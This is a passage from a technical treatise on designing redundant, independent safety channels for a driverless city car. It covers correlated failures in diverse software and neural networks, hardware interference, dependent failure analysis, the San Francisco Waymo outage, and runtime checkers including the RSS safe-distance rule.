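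| Overlap between the channels' hard encounters | People whom both channels miss, per million |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81 |
| Half of each channel's hard encounters | 41 |
| Only what chance would produce (1 in 100 of each channel's hard encounters) | 1 |
| None | 0.2 |

The last row might describe a camera that performs poorly only in the dark and a radar that performs poorly only with people standing still beside metal railings in daylight. If the difficult conditions for the two channels overlap even modestly, most of the shared misses return, because nearly all of them occur in encounters that are hard for both. Designers therefore gain more by finding and removing a shared weakness than by adding differences that leave it in place.

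Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, distinguish two policies for managing development teams. A manager can keep the teams apart and hope they make different mistakes, or force diversity by making them use different methods. The paper also describes *functional diversity*, in which subsystems do the same job from different inputs and on different principles. For example, an aircraft may have several instruments that estimate altitude from different physical effects. A camera channel and a radar channel are the equivalent in a car.

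These results show that better-than-independent channels are possible, but a designer can't use them to determine whether a particular pair qualifies, because nobody knows θ for a real detector on every street. That evidence has to come from experiments that count how often separately built systems fail on the same input.

### Programs that people and AI agents wrote separately

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic experiment. 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of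 a reference program.

The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of tests. But in 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened in about 126 tests, a figure that follows from the test statistic Knight and Leveson report. In two of the tests, eight versions failed.

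The shared mistakes came from the difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the point where the program measures the angle can be in the middle or at one end. Two of the versions with this mistake used different algorithms, and it caused 231 failures in one and 37 in the other. Even so, whenever the second version failed, the first did too.

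The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, so the result might not apply to industry. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that it might not extend to other programs, but pointed out that their most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

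In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and testing software. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were run on a million more. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

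Most of the failing programs had trouble with the same geometry problem, which was deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can enclose them if they form a long, flat triangle. Using a different programming language did not reliably prevent the mistake. Among the pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same tests.

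When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures still fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, though the worst groups failed 419 times. However, one very poor program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so voting was much less effective against the mistakes they shared.

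These were all conventional programs, so the results apply most directly to the written rules in the city car's radar channel. If AI agents write the software for both channels, using agents from different companies will not rule out a shared bug.

### Networks that share data, design or viewpoint

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the same effect in small neural networks. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and varied the training images, the number of layers, and how the initial weights were set. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71, and neither an extra layer nor different initial weights changed it. When the networks learned from separate images, the correlation fell to 0.58. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, separate training images lowered it from about 0.74 to 0.65.

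If two channels each missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses had a correlation of 0.58, both would miss the same pedestrian about 580 times in a million. The second channel would catch fewer than half of the 1,000 pedestrians that the first one missed. This is only an illustration, because the letter networks made errors on about one image in ten, and the correlation may be different at much lower error rates.

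The researchers also sorted the images by how confident the networks were. Errors coincided almost perfectly when confidence was highest, but for networks trained on separate images the correlation was only about 0.25 when confidence was lowest. This pattern is bad for safety because a confidence check lets confident mistakes through. Wrong labels in the test set may explain some of it, since they would make two correct networks appear to be wrong together.

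Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to remove the correlation during training by penalising each network for repeating the other's mistakes. A mild penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy, previously 93.5%, by almost one percentage point. A severe penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3 but cut the networks' average accuracy from 91% to 72%.

Different viewpoints worked better. Five networks each looked at three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. At that correlation, two channels that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would both miss about one in 4,000. The researchers caution that the result does not apply directly to cameras, radar and lidar, which differ much more than two views of a digit.

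An extra layer is a minor change to a network, and greater differences in design seem to matter more. Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for insurers, compared image-recognition networks with simpler networks and with methods based on decision trees in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025). On small photographs, models of the same type made similar mistakes, while the mistakes of different types generally had less in common. However, they used only 2,000 training images and did not try to make the models accurate, so part of the difference may reflect how much worse some types were at the task. They also warn that models adapted from the same pretrained model are likely to inherit its defects. Two detectors in a car could therefore share defects if both were built on one pretrained network.

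The most relevant test for a car is from October 2026. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used a driving simulator to compare several detectors on one camera with one detector on several cameras. They proposed two metrics, which they calculate from all the objects that are really in an image or that any detector reports:

- *Cov_OD*, or coverage, is 1 minus the average share of objects on which every detector is wrong.
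- *Cer_OD*, or certainty, is 1 minus the average share of objects on which at least one detector is wrong.

Suppose an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The system's reliability lies between those two values, whatever rule the designer uses to combine the detectors.

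| Set-up | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| The same detector on five cameras, up to 60 cm to either side | 0.903 | 0.687 |
| Three detectors from the same family (YOLO) | 0.869 | 0.733 |
| Two detectors of different designs (FCOS and SSD) | 0.929 | 0.678 |
| Five detectors, one camera | 0.956 | 0.628 |

Two detectors of different designs covered more of each other's errors than three from the same family. Moving the camera also helped, though less than changing the detector. Littlewood and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers reran some of Knight and Leveson's faulty programs on slightly altered inputs. The chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A small camera shift is similarly unreliable because it may remove one blind spot and leave another.

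Even with five detectors, all of them were wrong on 4.4% of objects. This rate isn't directly comparable with the city car's budget of one miss in a million, because Nagao and Machida count false reports as well as misses and judge single images rather than whole encounters. Their images also come from one simulated town. The metrics are more useful for choosing between pairs of detectors than for predicting how often a car will hit someone.

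### Which differences are worth paying for

The table ranks six ways of making channels different, starting with the one that has the best evidence.

| What differs | Evidence that it separates failures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor physics | Clear physical reasons, established use in aircraft, and the low correlation between viewpoints that Gottschalk and colleagues measured | Some people are hidden from every sensor |
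| Model type | Direct tests by Nagao and Machida and by Li and colleagues | Small changes, such as an extra layer, do almost nothing |
| Training data | A direct test by Gottschalk and colleagues, with a moderate effect | Both collections may lack the same rare cases |
| A non-learned method | Good reasons but little measurement | Conventional programs share mistakes too |
| Development team | Knight and Leveson found shared mistakes across two universities | Separate teams find the same things difficult |
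| Labels | Good reasons only, since none of these experiments varied them | Labellers often follow similar rules |

Using sensors that rely on different physics comes first because the physical reasons for it are unusually clear, even though no experiment here measured the correlation between camera and radar failures. Darkness removes the light a camera needs but does not affect radar, which sends out its own radio waves. A different network on the same camera still gets the same dark image.

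A non-learned method ranks fourth for strength of evidence, but engineers can review its rules, and it can't inherit gaps from training data or labels because it uses neither. The city car's radar channel differs from the detector in sensor physics, method, data and labels, so it is a better choice than a second camera network that differs only in its training images.

Redundant networks can fail together because of their labels, which are easy to overlook as a cause. If labellers aren't told whether someone on a mobility scooter counts as a pedestrian, two networks may both learn to ignore such people, even if they have different designs and training images. A second group could write its own labelling instructions fairly cheaply, and disagreements between the two groups would show where the definition of a pedestrian is unclear.

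Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements more likely. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing's reason was that separation would restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, which is an important defence against such mistakes. Each company did use different types of processor in its redundant computers. For the city car, it would make sense for both teams to discuss what counts as a pedestrian in danger but keep their designs and test results separate.

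Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers never to assume that failures are independent, and to base estimates of correlation on experimental data where possible. Their test vehicle, a converted golf cart, measures distance mainly with a lidar and uses a stereo camera as a check. They say that judging this arrangement would require a detailed analysis of how the two channels' failures are correlated. The analysis would also go out of date, because retraining can improve a network's average performance while introducing new mistakes, some of which the other channel may already make.

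### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor

Mobileye and Tesla have drawn opposite conclusions about sensor diversity. Mobileye has argued for two separate perception systems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the car by itself. Tesla began leaving radar out of new cars in 2021 and relies on cameras.

Mobileye's case rests on multiplying small probabilities. If each system independently fails in one hour out of 10,000, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Amnon Shashua, the company's chief executive, has compared this to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same time. Mobileye also argues that separate systems need far less test driving.

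Multiplying two systems' failure rates to estimate how often they fail together ignores causes that affect both. Thick fog weakens both cameras and lidar, and a parked van can hide a child from every sensor on the car. With a correlation of only 0.01, the two systems would fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times more often than the multiplication suggests. A company can't easily prove that the correlation is lower. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability.

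Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which one to rely on when their readings conflict. In 2021 Tesla's engineers described cars slowing unnecessarily because the radar had picked up a bridge. The company also points out that people drive by sight, and that roads, signs and signals are designed for eyes. Using a single type of sensor is also cheaper and lets engineers concentrate on improving one system.

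The arithmetic gives that last point some support. A camera system that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 misses 100 in a million. Two systems that each miss one in 1,000, with a correlation of 0.08 between their misses, both miss the same pedestrian about 81 times in a million. If dropping the other sensors made the cameras ten times better, Tesla would therefore lose very little. But a developer could also add radar to the better camera system. Cameras alone would have to improve another hundredfold to meet the city car's failure budget.

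The argument about disagreement is weaker. When a camera-only car misses a pedestrian, it has no disagreement to resolve only because nothing else in the car has detected the person. A second sensor does bring false alarms, but designers can manage these with, for example, a third channel or an arbiter that waits before acting. The comparison with human drivers is also weak, because people hit pedestrians in the dark too, and a driverless car is supposed to do better.

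Tesla's cars have several cameras, and Nagao and Machida's results suggest that placing them in different positions provides some redundancy, but low sun or fog can still affect many of them at once. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust while the company's "Full Self-Driving" system was in use. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. An investigation does not establish the cause, but these are the conditions in which a radar would be most likely to detect something the cameras missed.

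For the city car, the evidence favours using different kinds of sensor, but it doesn't justify multiplying the channels' failure probabilities together, as Mobileye does. The case for different sensors may be weaker in a car with an attentive driver, who already serves as a diverse second channel.

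## Keeping the learned component separate from what must not fail

The city car's radar channel uses a different sensor, method and data from the camera detector, so it has a good chance of finding people the detector misses. But a crash in the detector's software might stop the radar channel, and so might a loose connector that feeds both channels.

### Spreading failures and shared causes

A *cascading failure* starts in one element and causes another to fail. For example, if the detector's computer short-circuits and pulls down the voltage on a supply line it shares with the radar, the radar fails too. A flat battery would also disable both, but that is a common-cause failure because neither device caused the other to fail. A fuse stops the short circuit from spreading but doesn't protect against a flat battery.

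In ISO 26262, *freedom from interference* means that no cascading failure from one element can lead another to violate a safety requirement. Engineers may need it in only one direction, for example to protect a critical program from a less critical one. *Independence* is stricter because it rules out cascading failures in both directions and common-cause failures. Redundant channels and ASIL decomposition both require independence.

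Separation also saves work. Under ISO 26262, developers who mix programs of different ASILs must either develop all the software to the highest level or show that the lower-rated programs cannot interfere with the higher-rated ones. AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes common standards for vehicle software, explains this requirement in its *Overview of Functional Safety Measures*. If the city car's detector ran beside the radar software without such protection, the network would have to meet ASIL D.

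These measures deal with faults. Werling and colleagues note that engineers can often remove the shared causes of hardware and software faults by technical means, but can only reduce the shared causes of poor perception.

### Memory, timing and messages

ISO 26262 sorts the ways one program can disturb another into three groups: memory, timing and execution, and exchange of information. A learned component can disturb other programs in all three.

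Suppose the software around the city car's network reserves memory for 200 detected objects, and at a street festival the network outputs 230. A program with no length check writes the last 30 into whatever lies next in memory, which might be the radar channel's list of obstacles. A *memory protection unit* is a circuit that prevents this. It stores which regions each program may write to, blocks any other write, and raises an alarm.

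Such a unit often sits inside one processor core and restricts only that core's memory access. AUTOSAR warns that other cores, and the controllers that copy data straight into memory, bypass it. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip on which most networks run, can bypass it too. Devices like these need a separate unit to restrict their access, the *input/output memory management unit*. Several devices share this unit, and *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) cautions that competition for it can disrupt the timing of urgent tasks. Memory protection also doesn't separate programs within the same partition, so the network's software needs its own partition.

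Timing failures are less obvious. A typical network does the same amount of arithmetic for every image, but the step that merges overlapping detections takes longer when there are more of them. On a shared processor, the detector could therefore take processing time from the radar software in a crowd, where a collision could injure the most people. The usual remedy is to give each task an *execution budget*. The operating system measures how long the task runs and intervenes when it has used up its budget. It can also limit how long a task may lock a shared resource and how often the task may start. AUTOSAR prefers budgets to deadlines because a task can miss its deadline simply through being delayed by another task.

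Developers usually also add a watchdog. One kind measures the time between two checkpoints, but AUTOSAR points out that it detects nothing if the program never reaches the second. A watchdog's most drastic reaction is to restart the whole chip. If the radar software runs on the same chip as the detector, a restart to recover a frozen detector would leave the car without either channel until it finished.

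If the detector's computer freezes, it might keep sending its last report, "no person ahead", twenty times a second. To catch this and other faults, the sender adds a counter, an identifier and a checksum to each message. The receiver can then reject messages that are repeated, misdirected or altered, and can tell when none arrive. About one randomly scrambled message in 256 would pass the 8-bit checksum in AUTOSAR's simplest scheme, compared with about one in four billion for the 32-bit checksum in a later scheme.

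Like a channel's other self-checks, message checks can't detect a missed pedestrian. They also can't deliver a brake request over a network that a faulty computer has flooded, so under the segregation guideline, the radar channel has its own link to the brakes.

### Competition for one memory

A *hypervisor* divides one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system and region of memory. It keeps their data apart well, but *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* explains that it cannot fully guarantee their timing, because the virtual machines still share a cache (a small, fast memory close to the processor), the main memory and the bus that connects them. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) likewise describes interference as a significant challenge on AUTOSAR's platform for powerful computers, but it describes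 the protection on AUTOSAR's older platform for small controllers as robust.

*Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured how much a language model running on the GPU slows robotics tasks running on the main processor. The tasks included estimating distances from two camera images and mapping obstacles from lidar scans. On an Nvidia DGX Spark, a compact computer whose main processor and GPU share one memory, they took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long when the language model was running. On a server whose GPU had its own memory, the language model had no effect on them.

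Cutting the language model from 48 GPU cores to 8 left most of the slowdown in place, because the two processors were competing for memory, not cores. The computer also has no counters that show how much memory traffic each program causes.

A slowdown of this size would use up almost all of the city car's spare stopping distance. Suppose its radar software takes 0.2 seconds (an invented figure) of the half second between a person coming into view and the brakes taking hold. If the software took 2.5 times as long, it would need 0.5 seconds, and the car would travel another 4.2 metres before braking, with only about 4.3 metres to spare.

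Zhang and Ma propose a scheduler that cuts the model's work into short pieces and runs each piece only if the urgent tasks can still finish on time. In their tests, it kept missed deadlines within a target of 2%. A limit on the average isn't enough, because it still allows several misses in a row. At 50 km/h, a car that updates its radar picture 20 times a second travels 0.7 metres between updates, so it could tolerate missing one update but not ten in a row.

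The rest of the system can also interfere with the learned component. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of robots that carry large models on board, reports that realistic sensor traffic can slow a robot's control network from about 30 frames a second to between 6 and 12 just by competing with it for memory.

Where the hardware allows it, engineers can limit how much memory traffic each program generates. *H-MBR* (2025) describes a hypervisor that reserves a share of memory bandwidth for each virtual machine, and *ROSGuard* (2025) proposes looser control, adjusted every few milliseconds, for applications built on the robotics software ROS 2. For GPU work on a self-driving bus, *UrgenGo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave priority to the most urgent tasks and cut the share of missed deadlines by 61% compared with the best earlier scheduler. That is a large improvement,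 but it does not establish the upper bound on delay that a safety argument requires.

Several networks may also share one GPU, for example when a designer runs three detectors on one chip and takes a vote. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, ran pairs of image-recognition networks on one GPU and counted how often an answer came late. Hardware partitions, which divide both cores and memory, worked best, although the largest networks still produced some late answers at high rates. Only the data-centre GPU offered these partitions. On the small chips meant for vehicles and robots, the researchers could reserve cores for each network but could not divide the memory.

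On the smallest of these chips, reserving separate cores for each network failed for a different reason. Two networks running together drew about 20 watts, the most the chip allows, so the chip cut its clock speed to about half, which slowed both networks. On a larger chip with a 50-watt limit, the isolation was nearly ideal.

Even when partitioning works, it slows the learned component. With half of the smallest chip's cores, the largest network processed 18 images a second instead of 33. At 50 km/h, the city car would travel 0.77 metres between images instead of 0.42.

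### No direct path to the brakes

Protecting memory and timing keeps the learned component from disabling other software, but the component can still send a dangerous command through the interfaces it is allowed to use. To prevent this, designers use *functional segregation*, which restricts what the learned component can do to the rest of the car.

In the city car, the detector and the planner that uses its reports can operate the brakes and steering only by sending requests to a *gateway*. This small program runs on its own processor and passes on only commands within fixed limits. Like the steering limiter in an ordinary lane-keeping system, the gateway doesn't need to perceive the road and can meet ASIL D.

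The gateway's steering limits should depend on the car's speed. A car travelling at speed *v* round a curve of radius *R* has a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*R*. If the gateway allows at most 3 metres per second squared (a figure chosen for illustration), the tightest curve it permits at 50 km/h has a radius of 64 metres. At 15 km/h the radius falls to about 6 metres. The same rule lets the car turn sharply into a side street and prevents a violent swerve at full speed.

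A gateway like this cannot protect the pedestrian if the detector misses them, because the fatal command, "Continue straight ahead at 50 km/h", is within every limit. Limits work best against dangerous extreme commands and are weak against a failure to act. The radar channel has to cover that case, and its brake request goes straight to the brakes so that a failed gateway can't block it.

Designers can apply the same idea to whole channels. Because the voting channels in Werling and colleagues' design can brake by themselves, the comfort channel has no safety-critical tasks, and its developers can concentrate on a smooth ride.

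The separation also has to hold on the input side, which is easier to overlook. Radar picks up reflections from drain covers, bridges and parked cars, and each one may cause a false stop. An engineer might try to reduce these by having the radar software discard any reflection where the camera detector reports empty road. False stops would fall sharply, and the change would probably look like an improvement in most tests. But whenever the detector missed a pedestrian, the radar software would discard that person's reflection too, so the two channels together would miss at least as many people as the detector alone.

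### Inputs that the hardware diagram leaves out

That radar channel would still appear entirely separate on a hardware diagram, with its own sensor, processor, power supply and wire to the brakes, because such diagrams seldom show where each piece of data came from.

A shared map is a common example of a dependency that can make two redundant channels fail together. Both may use it to decide which parts of the scene are road. If the city has moved a kerb since the map was made, both may fail to brake for someone in the new crossing because they classify that person as standing on the pavement.

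A *shared object list* has the same effect. Trackers follow objects from one moment to the next, and starting the radar's tracker from the list the main system has already compiled saves computation. But the radar's tracker may then also overlook anyone missing from that list.

*Shared calibration* is harder to find because it happens in a workshop. Calibration records which way each sensor points relative to the car. Suppose a technician aligns the camera and the radar using one target board, and the board is 3 degrees out. Both sensors then report a person who is 25 metres straight ahead as being about 1.3 metres to one side (25 × tan 3°). If the car brakes only for people within 1.2 metres of its centre line, neither channel triggers braking. Comparing the two channels does not reveal the error, because they agree.

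The three channels in Werling and colleagues' voting system are similarly linked, because they all use one estimate of where the lane is and each reads the car's speed. If the lane estimate were wrong, all three might decide that a vehicle partly blocking the lane was outside it. The designers reduce this risk by building the lane estimate from two sources, the camera and a map with satellite positioning. Their simplified calculation leaves out errors in both the lane estimate and the speed.

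An engineer can find such links by tracing every value the radar channel uses to the physical measurement, file or person it came from. The search has to include data loaded at the factory, in the workshop and through software updates. Some sharing is unavoidable because both channels need to know where the car is heading, but the radar channel can often get this from a simpler source, such as the steering angle, instead of the planner's intended path.

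### Dependent failure analysis

Part 9 of ISO 26262, which ISO marked for revision in July 2024, requires developers to look for such links systematically. A *dependent failure analysis* has four steps:

1. List the pairs of elements whose joint failure would violate a safety goal.
2. For each pair, list the *coupling factors*, which are the things that could connect their failures.
3. For each factor, identify a single event that could act through it on both elements.
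4. Decide whether to remove the link, make the event rarer, or detect it and stop the car in time.

The number of pairs grows quickly (ten elements form 45), so engineers set aside those whose joint failure is harmless. A checklist helps them examine the rest for shared power, clocks and cooling; shared information; shared surroundings, such as heat, water or a crash; shared communication links; and the same parts, tools or developers.

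The table applies the procedure to some of the city car's pairs. The fallback is the separate mode that drives at 15 km/h.

| Pair | Coupling factor | Shared cause | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar channels | Power supply | A short circuit or a flat battery | Two supplies, with a switch that disconnects a faulty one |
| Camera and radar channels | Position on the car | Packed snow or a minor collision covers both sensors | Mount the camera behind the windscreen and the radar in the bumper, and stop if both lose their view |
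| Camera and radar channels | Wheel-speed signal | Tyres of the wrong size make both misjudge the car's speed | The radar channel measures speed from stationary objects |
| Camera and radar channels | Calibration | One crooked target board | Different boards, and a check against the direction of travel |
| Camera channel and fallback | Cooling | A coolant leak | Air cooling for the fallback's computer |
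| Radar channel and fallback | Software updates | One faulty package goes to both | Update one, drive with it under supervision, then update the other |
| Radar channel and fallback | Road surface | Ice lengthens every stop | Lower the speed limit near freezing |

The last row is easy to miss because ice has nothing to do with electronics. Werling and colleagues describe a car that responds to a steering failure by braking. On a slippery road the brakes are also impaired, so the safe stop fails for the same reason that the steering did. If ice let the city car slow at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need about 55 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it could not stop in time even if it detected the pedestrian perfectly at 25 metres. From 15 km/h it would still stop in under 7 metres.

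Werling and colleagues also advise against dropping a factor just because it has a weak effect on each channel. If it affects several channels at once, it may still change the overall risk, so they keep it in their risk model.

### The San Francisco power cut

A dependent failure analysis that covers only the car can miss many causes of failure outside it. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out.

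Waymo (2026) described the cause in a filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. This had worked during smaller outages. Around 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, the answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

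At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a stop the car could not end without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently went well.

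*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that its records were not designed to count such incidents and that the effects of the cars can be hard to separate from those of the outage, but it believes the count is too low.

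*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a 2 March city hearing by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure appears to count stops as cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. The summary also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo's representative told the commission in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

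No account suggests that the cars' sensors or computers failed. The fleet was highly redundant in the sense that each car had its own. But all the cars used the same rule for requesting confirmation and relied on the same limited number of people to give it. A single event increased the number of requests and made slow answers more harmful. According to the hearing summary, the surge also delayed answers on the hotline, so emergency crews who needed a car moved had to wait too.

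Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the city car's fleet of 2,000 has 20 remote assistants who each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day the fleet sends 10 a minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant.

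The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if the outage had also taken down the wireless networks, the cars could have received no remote help. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve when the system treats each car as independent. He has long argued that a pause in a live traffic lane should not count as a minimal risk condition. The city car's designers should take this seriously, because a car stopped in front of an ambulance could meet a definition that requires only a stable stop.

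Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars need fewer confirmations there. Reducing the need for help is probably better than hiring enough staff for the worst day, because it makes the cars less dependent on a shared queue. But the marking is itself a new shared input, and a wrongly marked region would mislead every car in it. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. SFMTA disagreed and asked for emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, which seems sounder given how the queue behaves.

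For the city car, the analysis must also treat any two cars in the fleet as a pair, because remote assistance is a coupling factor that could make both fail together. A suitable measure would let a car ask for help but require that it can clear a junction even if no answer comes.

### What separation costs

Carmakers are putting more functions on fewer computers, a trend *H-MBR* attributes to pressure to reduce size, weight, power and cost. Every extra computer needs a housing, cooling and cables, and each connector is another part that can fail. In an electric car, the power used for computing also reduces driving range.

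Full duplication is expensive, so some engineers look for a compromise. In *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles*, Stoffel (2025) notes that the specialised chips needed for machine learning do not by themselves meet the required safety level for random hardware faults. His design runs the driving software on two computers and compares their results. A third, general-purpose computer repeats the calculation only when the results differ, to show which of the two is wrong. The car can then continue without needing a complete third channel.

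In tests on a bench and in a heavy truck, the worst-case time to deal with a fault was 3.2 seconds. At 50 km/h the city car would travel 44 metres in that time, so it would still need a separate channel that could brake at once.

A chip that combines everything can still include a protected area, with its own processor cores and memory for critical software. This can give good freedom from interference but not independence, because overheating, a cracked circuit board or loss of the chip's power supply would disable the protected area along with the rest of the chip. That may be acceptable in a car with an attentive driver.

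The city car needs more separation than that, but it doesn't need two of everything. Its detector, planner and passenger screens can share a powerful central computer if a hypervisor keeps them apart. The radar channel and the gateway do much simpler work and can run on small processors elsewhere in the car, with a second power supply. Suppose the central computer draws 400 watts and the two small ones draw 10 watts each (invented figures). The separation then adds 5% to the computers' power consumption, whereas a second central computer would add 100%.

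The delay is also small. If the gateway holds each command for 5 milliseconds, the car travels 7 centimetres further before it responds, out of the 4.3 metres it has to spare. The engineering time is probably a larger burden, because somebody has to repeat the search for shared inputs whenever a supplier, a map or a piece of software changes.

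## Building the checker, the switch and the fallback

After engineers separate the city car's radar channel from the detector, they still have to decide what the channel checks, how it takes control from the main system, and what the car does afterwards.

### What a checker can test

A checker can examine the network's input, its confidence, its output, or the car's planned path.

Engineers often test the input with an *autoencoder*, a second network that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, the checker treats the input as *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the training data. But the autoencoder is also a learned component and fails on some inputs.

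Confidence is easier to test, because most detectors already attach a score to each object they report. Engineers choose the lowest score that counts as a detection. Raising this threshold removes more false detections but also discards more real people. No practical threshold helps with a pedestrian whom the network scores near zero.

A checker can also reject implausible answers, such as a pedestrian who floats in the air or jumps ten metres between two images. Anyone can read and review such rules, but implausible readings are sometimes true. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. Its monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, as specified, and the main displays went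 blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

Checking the planned path doesn't require judging how the network reached its answer, but it catches only the dangers that the checker's rules describe. In simulated drives in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026), a faulty planner skipped required checkpoints or entered restricted areas without causing a collision. Monitors that checked only for collisions detected none of these faults. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its trip had a detection rate of 59%, and the share of successful trips rose from 44% to 73%. The city car would need a similar extra rule to keep it out of a street the police had closed.

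### A rule for keeping a safe distance

The best-known rule for checking a path comes from *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

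Here v is the car's speed and w is the speed of the car ahead. ρ is the response time, and a is the car's maximum acceleration during that time. The car then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than c. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping, which reduces the gap needed.

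Suppose the city car follows another car at 50 km/h. It takes half a second to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 7. If the car ahead can brake at 8, the safe gap is 11 metres. For a person standing in the road, the speed w is zero and the distance rises to 23 metres. This is 2 metres more than the car's usual stopping distance, because the formula allows for the car still accelerating when the person appears.

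The distance the rule gives depends heavily on the assumed response time. *Hermes Seal* (2026) applies the rule to a stationary object at 30 mph (48 km/h) with a response time of one second and gets 25.6 metres. The car covers more than half of that distance before it starts braking. At that speed and response time, it could not stop for a pedestrian 25 metres ahead.

RSS also requires the car to start braking at b or harder within the response time once the gap falls below d, and to keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead, if the assumptions hold. One assumption is that the car ahead never reverses, so the formula doesn't cover a person running towards the car.

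*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the same result with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, and derived working code from the proven model. The original derivation of this short formula contained a small error. An engineer at a car-parts company found it and posted it on LinkedIn, and Braun (2018) corrected it in *Minimum safe distance*.

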